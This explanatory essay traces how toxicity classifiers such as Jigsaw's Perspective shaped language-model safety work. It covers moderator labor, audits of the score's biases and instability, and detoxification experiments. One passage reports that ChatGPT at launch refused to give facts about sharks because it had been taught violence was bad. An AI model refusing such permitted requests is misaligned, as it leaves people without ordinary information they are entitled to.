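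OpenAI's paper *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes regular meetings to discuss texts on which outside annotators and OpenAI's auditors disagreed. After each round, OpenAI made the instructions more detailed, much as Facebook had lengthened its guidelines. Its codes combined a subject with a degree of severity, so V1 meant threats or support for violence and V2 meant extremely graphic violence. The billing document for Sama's image pilot used the same type of code. Sama's text labels may have helped train the paper's classifier, although OpenAI's statement to Time mentioned only "a tool".

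Perrigo's article is strong evidence that OpenAI bought moderation labor and organized it by moderation categories. It is weaker evidence about the company's priorities, because a $200,000 contract shows little about what else its safety researchers were doing. The word "toxic" also comes mostly from Perrigo's narration and his paraphrase of OpenAI, while the workers he quotes talk about how the reading affected them.

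### Later accounts from data workers

Abdelkadir and colleagues surveyed 134 African moderators, recruited through moderators' online groups, and interviewed 15 of them. Most had worked for contractors serving Meta or TikTok. On a standard ten-question scale of psychological distress, 55% had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, with rates of 78% among Meta's moderators and 47% among TikTok's. The difference between the companies may be partly because former moderators were more distressed than current ones, and all the Meta moderators had left the job, while more than half of the TikTok moderators were still in it. People with bad experiences may also have been more likely to respond.

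In the interviews, moderators blamed the content, but also expired work permits, poor pay and wellness programs that didn't help. An employer could change many of these conditions without changing the content, which complicates the picture of moderators as people contaminated by dirty material.

The labelers who helped shape a model's standards differed between companies. Unlike Sama's workers, those Anthropic hired for an early project on training a model with human feedback all lived in the United States, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025). About 68% were white, and more than 70% had an undergraduate or master's degree.

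Newer accounts also cover red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model produce harmful answers so that developers can prevent them. Unlike moderators, who review what other people have posted, red-teamers have to invent the situation, often by playing a role, and draw the harmful material out of the model. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that working with the model in this way carries mental health risks of its own. In interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), one red-teamer described a large outside team that a company had hired solely to label harmful output. Another said that women had gradually ended up doing all the testing for AI pornography.

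### Staff who moved to AI companies

Dave Willner joined Facebook in 2008 to help users reset their passwords. He became one of its first moderators and wrote its first systematic content policies, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He later built Airbnb's community policy team. After leaving Airbnb in 2021, he became OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, the usual name for the department that handles platform abuse. While there, he appeared on the Integrity Institute podcast episode *GPT4* with Todor Markov, the researcher behind OpenAI's moderation classifier, to discuss what platform and AI safety work have in common.

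In a talk at Harvard in March 2024, Willner compared steering language models to moderating content (transcript in Iyer, 2024, *Dave Willner on Moderating with AI*). To steer a model, developers collect examples of good answers and train the model to produce more like them. Someone has to sort the good answers from the bad, which Willner considered the same task as sorting posts under a content policy. Developers also filter users' requests and the model's answers, as platforms filter posts. He said these methods have "a lot of shared DNA" with moderation. They can also fail in similar ways. OpenAI had taught ChatGPT that violence was bad, and at launch it refused to give facts about sharks.

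He also said that when Facebook first sent nudity moderation to contractors in India, its rules listed specific things to remove and anything else that was sexually explicit. The moderators began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands because they used their own sense of decency to interpret the vague part of the rule. The same thing could happen when workers label text for a language model. Markov and colleagues warned that imprecise instructions make annotators fall back on subjective judgment, and wrote detailed definitions to prevent it.

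Others contributed moderation experience for shorter periods. Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues note in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (2024) that OpenAI consulted more than 50 experts, mainly from trust and safety and from cybersecurity, to test GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Red-teaming came from the American military by way of cybersecurity, so these tests drew on other fields besides moderation. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic asked trust and safety professionals how to protect the testers, and then gave workers warnings, previews and the option to skip a transcript.

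A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team, writing in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation*, recalls facing 15 years of moderation dilemmas all at once. But the essay also explains how chatbots differ from platforms. Platforms had learned to catch abuse by how it was shared, often with little attention to what a post said. Private conversations with a chatbot aren't shared that way, so the safety team has to rely mostly on the words. This is a practical reason for judging models by their text, and it doesn't depend on the toxicity metaphor. The essay adds that a platform decides whether a post stays up, while a developer has to decide what the model should say in the first place. Forum AI's business is evaluating models' answers, so it has an interest in that conclusion.

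Lucy Vasserman, the Jigsaw engineer, had the widest view of how far a moderation tool spread. The AI companies she named to Tech Brew had used Perspective both to reduce harmful training data and to evaluate their models' output. She described the test that Gehman and colleagues had built around it as "really the standard evaluation technique for toxicity", though toxicity is only part of safety. Vasserman knew who used her product, Willner knew how OpenAI steered ChatGPT, and the Sama workers knew what they had labeled, but none of them was in a position to know how many researchers elsewhere chose their topics because of the toxicity framing.

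## Audits of the toxicity score

Many researchers measured toxicity with Perspective. Auditors tested the construct validity of its toxicity score, meaning how well it captured the concept Jigsaw claimed to measure. If the score missed much offensive language, research that relied on it was even narrower than its focus on toxicity implied.

### How Jigsaw built the score

According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, and its documentation didn't mention this limit. It also scored text without its context, so a slur got the same score whether a stranger used it as an attack or a member of the targeted group used it among friends.

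Context can also make a text seem more toxic. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, annotators judged a larger share of samples toxic when they had context. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events*, go further and argue that no text is toxic by itself. They define toxicity as arising when an audience perceives a breach of its norms and feels stress from it, so an obscene insult in Chinese is not toxic to a recipient who can't read Chinese. This definition fits Jigsaw's original concern with people leaving discussions, but it is hard to apply to a language model benchmark, where the output may have no reader. Berezin and his co-authors accept that a text classifier can estimate the breach of norms, provided its users state the context they assume.

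The looser wording that Jigsaw gave its raters also affected the score. Raters could label a comment toxic if it was either rude or likely to make people leave a discussion, while the published definition required both. A rude joke that nobody minded could therefore count as toxic in the training data without meeting the definition that Perspective's users saw.

The link between toxicity and leaving is uncertain. Hartmann and colleagues cite a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and others (2025), in which removing toxic content from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there. In the Wikimedia survey, harassed people said they participated less. These findings can both be true, since toxic posts may hold onlookers' attention while driving away the people they target, but a single score for each text can't represent both effects.

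Jigsaw calibrated the scores on a sample in which half the comments were toxic. Even if a score were the correct probability that a comment in that sample was toxic, it would be far too high for a forum where toxic comments are rare.

Suppose that 0.7 is a correct probability in the half-toxic sample. Suppose also that toxic comments get the same spread of scores on the forum as in the sample, and that harmless comments do too, so that only the proportion of toxic comments differs. In the sample, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 1 before anyone looks at its score and 0.7 to 0.3 afterward. The evidence in the score has therefore multiplied the odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. On a forum where one comment in 100 is toxic, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same evidence gives:

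odds = (1/99) × 2.33 ≈ 0.0236

probability = 0.0236 / (1 + 0.0236) ≈ 2.3%

Suppose a forum has 10,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic, and that 7% of the toxic comments and 3% of the harmless ones score about 0.7. Then 7 toxic comments and 297 harmless ones get that score. Only 7 of those 304 comments are toxic, which is again 2.3%.

Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, understood the adjustment mainly as a way to keep 0.8 useful as a moderation threshold whenever Jigsaw updated the underlying model, though Jigsaw had not published the full method. To check the scores against human judgment, they took 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election, drawn evenly from across the range of scores, and asked five trained annotators to judge each one by Jigsaw's definition. A tweet with a score of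 about 0.7 had a probability of only 0.2 that the majority would call it toxic. Part of the gap may be due to strict annotators, who each called between 12 and 103 tweets toxic.

Perspective still ranked the tweets well: a toxic tweet scored higher than a non-toxic one about 90% of the time. That is good enough for a newspaper that wants its moderators to see the worst comments first. Counting toxic texts is harder because the total depends on the threshold. One candidate, Ivan Lewis, received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten above 0.7. Researchers who reported what share of a language model's output was toxic had the same problem.

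### Identity terms

Within months of Perspective's launch, users found that it gave high scores to harmless statements about identity. Fortune (2017) reported that "I am a gay black woman" had scored 87%, an example Engadget had noted. According to Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, Jigsaw had tried to prevent such errors by auditing its raters' labels for accuracy, but the problem was which comments contained the identity terms.

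Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied the problem from inside Jigsaw. Their training data consisted of 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If 9.6% of the training comments were toxic, as in the researchers' test set, then more than half of those containing "gay" were toxic:

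(0.03 × 0.096) / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

Because the training data contained so few harmless uses of the word, a classifier could reduce its training errors by treating the word itself as a sign of toxicity.

To measure this bias, the researchers put identity terms into templates such as "I hate all [term]" and "I am a [term] person, ask me anything". This gave them 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. They then compared the false positive rate for each term (the share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flagged) with the rate for the whole set, and added up the differences:

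total difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the overall false positive rate, and FPRₜ is the rate for term t. A classifier with the same false positive rate for every term would have a total of zero.

The remedy was to add 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, chosen to bring the share of toxic examples for the worst-affected terms into line with the rest of the data. The total difference fell by 29%. It rose by 5% in a control classifier trained with 4,620 randomly chosen passages, so the improvement came from the choice of passages and not just from more data. The classifier's performance on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed.

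These were research classifiers rather than the live service, and the remedy removed only part of their bias. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google rates People of Color and gays as “toxic”* describes a test of the live service with 198 phrases in English, French and German. "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence with "French man" in place of "Black woman" scored 3%. Neither score would have triggered removal at the usual thresholds, but the difference could affect the order of comments on a site that ranked them by toxicity.

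### Dialect, annotators and language

Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also overrated the toxicity of African American English. They cite a 2019 study by Maarten Sap and others that documented the same pattern in academic classifiers. In 2022 Sap and others found that annotators who were more conservative, or who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic and more likely to rate African American English as toxic. A classifier trained on their labels could learn both tendencies. Outsiders couldn't establish whether this had happened with Perspective, because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were.

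Annotators can also disagree because their experiences differ. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. People from groups at risk of harassment, such as young adults and LGBTQ+ people, were more likely to call a random comment toxic, as were people who had been harassed. Tuning classifiers to personal views improved their accuracy by 86% on average.

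*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2025) found that scores also varied by language, with Perspective rating German text as significantly more toxic than text in other languages. The researchers analyzed millions of tweets and thousands of Wikipedia summaries, according to USC Information Sciences Institute's *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*. The summaries are useful evidence because German encyclopedia articles are unlikely to be ruder than those in other languages. When the researchers translated German tweets into English, the German versions scored 8.5% higher on average than the translations.

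Even that small difference would have led moderators using a fixed threshold to act on four times as many tweets and users in German as in English translation. When few tweets score above a threshold and many score just below it, a slight rise in all the scores can multiply the number above it. In Hindi, by contrast, the scores were too low. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

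### Incivility, counterspeech and misogyny

Some failures arose because researchers used the score to measure something other than toxicity. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study by Gervais and others (2025), who compared Perspective's scores for congressional tweets with human judgments of political incivility. At the best possible threshold, Perspective reached an F1 score of 0.33. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged tweets that really were uncivil, with recall, the share of uncivil tweets that the tool flagged:

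F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A tool that found a third of the uncivil tweets, and was right about a third of the tweets it flagged, would score 0.33. Jigsaw had not designed Perspective to detect political incivility, so this result counts more against that use of the tool than against the tool itself. Hartmann and colleagues found a similar mismatch in work on language models, where some researchers said they were studying safety but measured it with the toxicity score, without acknowledging the difference. This supports the claim that the toxicity framing narrowed safety research, though Hartmann and colleagues do not say how common the practice was.

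Perspective also often mistook objections to hate speech for hate speech. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw’s AI-powered toxic language detector is now processing 500 million requests daily* reports a test by researchers at Oxford, the Alan Turing Institute and two other universities. Perspective correctly classified only 15.6% to 18.4% of the sentences that denounced hate speech while quoting it or referring to it directly, but it recognized 66% of the hate speech that contained a slur.

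*Measuring Misogyny in Natural Language Generation* (2023) describes a test on machine-written text. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of a language model on posts from Reddit forums where men discussed loneliness and relationships. One copy was trained on r/Incels, which Reddit banned in 2017, and the other on r/ForeverAlone, which earlier research had found to be much less misogynistic. The researchers gave both models the prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts* and scored the output with Detoxify, an open classifier trained on some of Jigsaw's data. They had wanted to use Perspective but could not get permission to send it more than one request a second.

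The r/Incels model had a lower worst-case toxicity score than the original model before fine-tuning, but a larger share of its passages scored above a threshold than the r/ForeverAlone model's did, so the classifier's results were inconclusive. A simple list of misogynistic terms compiled by specialists showed that the r/Incels model was more misogynistic than the r/ForeverAlone model. These preliminary results suggest that a model trained on a notoriously misogynistic forum could do well on a general test of toxicity.

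### Rescoring old text

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time to correct its weaknesses. It warned users in its online announcement group that scores could change without notice, and users could not keep an older version. In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. They reported that the number of prompts labeled toxic fell by 49%, though their counts, 21,744 before and 11,676 after, imply a fall of 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

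Some of these changes were probably improvements. Many of the prompts that lost the toxic label contained words such as "black", "white" or "sex", and some of the largest drops in score were for prompts with foreign names or technical terms such as "Bitcoin". The prompts whose scores rose most seemed to contain slurs. Jigsaw may have reduced the kind of bias that Dixon and his colleagues had found, but each correction made new scores harder to compare with old ones.

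The changes affected public comparisons between companies' models. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* ranked 37 models, using scores calculated when each model was added. In April 2023, when the ranking was about six months old, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the stored output. The share of passages counted as toxic changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, although its text had not changed. The models with the lowest toxicity were not strongly affected.

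Researchers developing ways to make models less toxic often compared new scores for their own methods with scores for competing methods taken from earlier papers. Because retraining the scoring tool usually lowered scores, this could make a new method look better than it was. For one method, the average worst-case score fell from 33.2% to 23.6% within months of publication, with no change in the text. Pozzobon and colleagues advised researchers to rescore all the text they compared, and to treat results as outdated if the text was unavailable.

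### One tool as filter, labeler and judge

Even an unchanging classifier can mislead researchers if they use it both to filter a model's training text and to grade the model. Suppose a classifier wrongly gives high toxicity scores to sentences in African American English. A developer who filters pretraining data with it removes many of those sentences, so the model learns to use the dialect less. When the developer runs the same classifier on the model's output, it flags little, and the loss of the dialect looks like a gain in safety. The toxicity score can't reveal this loss, but a test of how well the model understands the dialect could.

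Hartmann and colleagues report that Google and DeepMind filtered training text with Perspective, and that Cohere used a related method. They also describe a similar circularity in data labeling, where researchers used Perspective's scores as labels to train new classifiers and text-generation methods, then judged the results with Perspective or with benchmarks it had labeled. If Perspective mislabels 10 comments in a test set of 100, a new classifier that copies all of Perspective's labels, including the mistakes, will score 100%, while one that judges every comment correctly will score only 90%.

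Hartmann and colleagues conclude from a review of how researchers used Perspective that this practice amplified the tool's errors, but they did not measure how much the errors grew. They counted papers that used Perspective for filtering and papers that used it for testing, but those counts do not show how many models went through both. Human ratings can provide an independent check if the raters don't see Perspective's scores. Gehman and colleagues compared Perspective with their own judgments, but on only 200 texts.

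### Jigsaw's openness and the closure of Perspective

Some of the best evidence against Perspective came from Jigsaw itself. Its researchers published the finding about identity terms, and the company then ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Jigsaw's slides on unintended bias use the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today", with a toxicity score of 0.82, as an example of a naively trained model's mistakes. Jigsaw also lists among its publications a study showing that raters' identities affected how they labeled comments about identity.

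Most companies reveal much less about their moderation tools, and Rieder and Skop call Perspective an exception in many ways. Hartmann and colleagues accept that this openness distorts comparisons with other tools, since critics can't document the failures of tools they can't inspect. They also note that Perspective detected hate speech better than academic models in real-world tests, though all of them did badly. A researcher who rejected Perspective in 2020 would not necessarily have found anything better.

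Jigsaw's openness had limits. New Public's *When can we call machine learning ‘transparent’?* reports that the public demonstration stopped displaying ratings for phrases below a certain level of toxicity. After the change, typing "I am a Muslim" produced no rating. The writer considered this an improvement, but a visitor could no longer tell whether Jigsaw had removed the bias or the score had merely dropped below the cutoff.

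Jigsaw will close Perspective on December 31, 2026. In its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Jigsaw cites evolving AI capabilities and lower demand for a standalone tool. It is not offering users direct help with moving to another service. After the closure, researchers will be unable to check a published score by running the text again. They will also be unable to follow Pozzobon and colleagues' advice to rescore old and new text together, so they cannot fairly add a new model to a Perspective-based ranking.

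To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. The archive contains identifiers rather than the texts, so researchers have to obtain the original datasets, some of which may no longer be complete. They can then compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same material. Hartmann and colleagues have also asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines so that others can investigate where the biases came from. They warn against simply switching to OpenAI's free moderation service, because OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing its name.

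## Experiments in making models less toxic

Despite its flaws, Perspective let researchers run experiments in which they altered a language model, had it write thousands of passages, and checked whether the toxicity scores fell. They used the term "detoxification" for any method meant to make a model produce less toxic text.

### The standard test

Gehman and colleagues took the prompts for RealToxicityPrompts from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Toxic sentences are rare online, so they picked 25,000 sentences from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. They cut every sentence in half, scored both halves and kept the first as the prompt. The prompts averaged about 12 tokens (words or parts of words), and about 22% of them counted as toxic at the researchers' threshold of 0.5. Toxic sentences were usually toxic in only one half, so a harmless prompt could be the start of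 a toxic sentence.

A model then wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long. The continuations differed because the program chose each word at random, favoring more probable words. Perspective scored them all, and the researchers calculated two figures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all the prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more. For two prompts with highest scores of 0.9 and 0.3, the expected maximum toxicity is 0.6 and the toxicity probability is 50%.

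GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48% with non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 88% with toxic prompts. GPT-3, which was more than a thousand times larger than the version of GPT-2 tested, did no better, with a toxicity probability of 50% for non-toxic prompts. Even CTRL, when set to write like Wikipedia, reached 44%.

These percentages describe the worst of 25 attempts. If every continuation carries the same independent risk p, the chance of at least one toxic continuation is:

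1 − (1 − p)^25

If each continuation has a 2.6% risk of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 48%. Google used the RealToxicityPrompts prompts and Perspective scores to test its large model GLaM. *GLaM* (2021) remarks that even one toxic suggestion in 100 would probably be a serious problem for an application.

### Retraining, filtering and steering

The first approach to detoxification was further training. Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on about 150,000 documents with low toxicity scores, and its toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts fell from 48% to 23%. When they used toxic documents instead, the probability rose to 77%. Because only the choice of documents differed, the results are good evidence that training text affects how toxic a model's output is.

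Another approach was to remove toxic documents before training. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues tested this at DeepMind in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They trained copies of a model with 1.4 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) on versions of C4, from which Google had already removed pages containing words on Shutterstock's list. To make these versions, they dropped documents that scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05 on Perspective, leaving 85%, 57% or 22% of the corpus.

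Researchers could also steer the model's choice of words as it wrote, without changing its parameters. Gehman and colleagues tried the crudest version, forbidding GPT-2 to use any word on Shutterstock's list. This barely helped, since a model can write an insult or a threat in ordinary words. They had more success with PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state before each word, but it took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2. To save time, they drew only 10 continuations per prompt, which gave each prompt fewer chances to produce a toxic one. With 25 continuations, PPLM's toxicity probability of 17% could have been as high as 37%.

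Welbl and colleagues had their model generate up to four continuations and return the first that a classifier rated safe, or the least toxic if none passed. They trained a separate classifier for this so that they wouldn't be using Perspective both to filter the continuations and to measure their toxicity. The table gives the toxicity probability for each treatment.

| Model and treatment | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts | Tested by |
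|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, untreated | 48% | 88% | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2, forbidden words | 43% | 81% | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2, further training on non-toxic text | 23% | 59% | Gehman and colleagues |
| GPT-2, PPLM (10 continuations) | 17% | 49% | Gehman and colleagues |
| DeepMind's model, untreated | 44% | 87% | Welbl and colleagues |
| DeepMind's model, filter leaving 85% of documents | 28% | 63% | Welbl and colleagues |
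| DeepMind's model, filter leaving 22% of documents | 17% | 41% | Welbl and colleagues |
| DeepMind's model, choice of up to four continuations | 5% | 31% | Welbl and colleagues |
| DeepMind's model, strictest filter and choice of up to four | 1% | 8% | Welbl and colleagues |

For 327 prompts, every model that Gehman and colleagues tested, including those treated to make them less toxic, produced at least one continuation with a toxicity score of 0.9. Many of these prompts were toxic themselves, but others were innocuous and ended with an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of".

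### How DExperts steers a sentence

Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, found a faster way to steer. Before a language model picks a word, it computes a raw score called a logit for every word in its vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each one and dividing by the total. DExperts changes the logits before this conversion, with the help of two other language models. The expert is a model fine-tuned on comments that no annotator had called toxic, and the anti-expert is one fine-tuned on comments that at least half the annotators had. The formula is:

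P(next word) = softmax(z + α(z⁺ − z⁻))

Here z, z⁺ and z⁻ are the logits of the original (base) model, the expert and the anti-expert. The number α sets the strength of the steering, and α = 0 leaves the base model unchanged. The expert and anti-expert were trained on the same kind of online comments, so the patterns they share largely cancel out in the subtraction, leaving mostly the difference between toxic and non-toxic comments.

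Suppose the base model is choosing between just two words, an insult with a logit of 2.0 and a neutral word with a logit of 1.5. Without steering, the insult's probability is:

e^2.0 / (e^2.0 + e^1.5) ≈ 62%

The expert gives the insult 0 and the neutral word 1, while the anti-expert gives them 2 and 1. With α = 1, the new logits are:

insult: 2.0 + 1 × (0 − 2) = 0

neutral word: 1.5 + 1 × (1 − 1) = 1.5

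The insult's probability is now:

e^0 / (e^0 + e^1.5) ≈ 18%

At α = 2, the strength Liu and colleagues used in their main experiments, it would be about 3%. Steering can also affect words that no blocklist would contain. In their example, the sentence opening "When she rejected his advance, he grabbed" could continue with "her" or "his". Both words are harmless in themselves, but "her" is more likely to lead to a description of an assault, and the anti-expert favors it.

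Liu and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The method reduced the toxicity probability of a larger version of GPT-2 from 52% to 13%. Further training on non-toxic text reduced it to 36%, and GeDi, an earlier steering method that also uses a second model, reduced it to 22%. The text became somewhat less natural. Its perplexity under a larger model, which is roughly the number of equally likely words that model would be choosing among at each step, rose from 25 to 32.

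The method roughly matched GeDi after about three minutes of training on some 650 toxic comments. It needs only the base model's output, so it also worked on a version of GPT-3 that the researchers could access only through OpenAI's paid service. The same formula also controlled sentiment when they replaced the comments with film reviews, raising the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts from 50% to 94%.

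Human raters found a much smaller improvement than the Perspective scores showed. They compared single continuations from the two models and judged the DExperts version less toxic only 10% more often than they judged it more toxic. This is probably partly because most single continuations from either model were harmless, so the raters often had little difference to judge. The fall from 52% to 13% was measured on the worst of 25 continuations.

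### Where human raters disagreed with the score

Welbl and colleagues had at least three people judge each of 300 continuations per model. On average, the treatments that lowered Perspective's toxicity scores also lowered the raters' scores. But after the strongest treatments, the raters judged most of the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Many of these false positives mentioned identities. For the model with the strictest pretraining filter, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

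When a model rarely writes toxic text, false alarms outnumber correct ones, as they do on a forum where toxic comments are rare. Suppose 100 of a model's 1,000 continuations are toxic, and the classifier flags 80 of those along with 20 harmless ones, so that four in five alarms are correct. If detoxification leaves only 10 toxic continuations, the same error rates give 8 correct alarms and about 22 false ones. Researchers who kept trying to lower the score would then mostly be training the model to avoid harmless text that the classifier wrongly flags. Welbl and colleagues said it was unclear whether lower scores would further reduce real toxicity or only worsen the side effects.

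They also found that the test's limit of exactly 20 tokens could cut a word short, turning "assistant" into a swear word. They switched to longer samples and removed incomplete sentences, which brought the scores closer to human ratings.

### The cost to minority dialects and identities

Detoxified models also became worse at predicting harmless text, especially text by or about minorities. Researchers measure this with loss, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the words people actually wrote. The strictest filter in the DeepMind study raised the model's loss to about that of a model a third its size, and reduced its accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage from 50% to 35%.

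Filtering hurt the model's performance more on text about or by some groups than others. Before filtering, DeepMind's model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but afterward it was worse on those about women. Among ethnic groups, sentences about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it. Loss also rose more for tweets in African American English than for those in White-aligned English, although the model was already much worse at African American English before filtering.

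*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar harm from four methods applied to GPT-2. PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Untreated GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on tweets in African American English as on equivalent tweets in White-aligned English, and increasing GeDi's strength raised that ratio to almost 400. The methods were trained on website comments rather than tweets, which may explain some of the overall rise in perplexity but would not by itself explain why the rise was larger for one dialect.

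Xu and colleagues confirmed the pattern by asking people to compare continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect. The detoxified models tended to drift off topic when the prompt was in African American English. The researchers traced the problem to the labeled comments used by all four methods. As in Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, identity terms were too strongly correlated with the toxic label, and annotators unfamiliar with the dialect had mistaken it for rudeness. Training a model to avoid such comments also teaches it to avoid the dialect and mentions of minorities. Microsoft's chatbot Zo had already shown similar avoidance, as it would discuss Christianity but not Islam.

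Perspective's bias made one of these comparisons misleading. Welbl and colleagues gave their most heavily filtered model the beginnings of tweets in both dialects. By Perspective's scores, the model's toxicity probability was 22% for African American English and 14% for White-aligned English. Human raters found hardly any toxicity in either, with averages of 0.02 and 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference within the margin of error. A researcher relying on Perspective's scores would have concluded that the model needed more detoxification for African American English, the dialect that detoxification had harmed most.

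Loss can also hide such harm. If a filter on a model's output lets through at least a share ε of its attempts at a passage, the passage keeps at least that share of its original probability. For a passage of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than:

−(ln ε) / n

If a filter blocks 99 of every 100 attempts to write a 100-token passage about an actress, the loss rises by at most 4.6/100, or 0.046 per token. That increase is easy to overlook, even though the passage has almost vanished from the output. Welbl and colleagues concluded that a large difference in loss between groups is evidence of bias, but that a small one doesn't rule it out.

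### Whether to remove toxic text before training

Developers had been filtering pretraining text for years with little evidence about the effects. To study these effects, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). They also listed the filters used for 17 well-known models. Developers had filtered for quality in all 17 cases, but for toxicity in only four (T5, LaMDA, Chinchilla and BLOOM). By this count, toxicity filtering was far from universal even when attention to toxicity was at its height. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a survey of 55 papers, mostly reports on particular models, identified eight strategies for filtering out harmful text.

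Longpre and colleagues removed documents from C4 that scored above various Perspective thresholds. The filtered models wrote less toxic text, but they were also worse at recognizing toxicity, which matters for anyone using a model for moderation. Their answers to questions on unrelated subjects also got worse. Removing 14% of the data lowered average performance on question answering by 1.2%, and removing 39% lowered it by 2.7%. By contrast, removing the 8% of the data with the lowest toxicity scores raised performance by 1.7%.

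One explanation for these results is that a toxicity filter can remove good writing. Longpre and colleagues found that books contained more profanity and sexual content than other sources but also ranked high for quality. Filtering for quality had the reverse effect, improving most answers but making the models' output more toxic.

The filtered models may also have done worse just because they had less text to learn from. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested this on small models. Removing every toxic sentence, 3.39% of the corpus, reduced the models' social bias significantly and their performance slightly. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences lowered performance equally without reducing bias as much. In this experiment, performance fell because the models had less text, but the larger reduction in bias depended on removing toxic text in particular, which is a point in favor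 of filtering. The result may not carry over to large models.

Developers can avoid losing text by rewriting toxic passages instead of deleting them. In the BabyLM study, rewriting slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the model that did the rewriting added its own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that rewriting substantially reduced toxicity, with negligible effects on other tasks. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) describes a method that keeps the text, estimates which tokens contribute to toxic output, and suppresses their effect during training. The method reduced toxicity up to tenfold.

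Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argued for adding toxic text to pretraining data. They reasoned that few people still use a model straight after pretraining, so it should be judged by its behavior after developers have fine-tuned or steered it. They trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse. The 4chan text made up as much as 25% of the total.

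Before any treatment, training on 4chan data made the models more toxic. On RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100 was 31 for the model trained only on C4 and 46 for the one whose training data was 10% 4chan. After weak steering, the 4chan model was less toxic, scoring 20 to the C4 model's 25. Direct preference optimization, a form of fine-tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, left the 4chan model at 13 and the C4 model at 30.

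Li and colleagues explain this by how a model stores concepts. A concept corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of the model's internal numbers, but there are more concepts than dimensions, so directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept i as its largest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all j other than i

Each v is an arrow of length 1 along a concept's direction. If the arrows for toxicity and medicine overlap by 0.8, pushing the model 1 unit away from toxicity also pushes it 0.8 units away from medicine. In a toy model, a rare pattern became less entangled as the researchers added examples of it. Results from the larger models gave some support to this idea. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to the toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the model trained only on C4, compared with about 11 in the model trained on the most 4chan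 text.

Under strong steering, the 4chan model had a higher loss (3.23) than the C4 model (2.88). It is fairer, though, to compare settings that give about the same toxicity. To reach a toxicity score of roughly 20, the C4 model needed medium steering and had a loss of 2.72, while the 4chan model needed only weak steering and had a loss of 2.65. The 4chan model therefore had a small advantage on this test, which shrank when 4chan's share of the training data went much above 10%.

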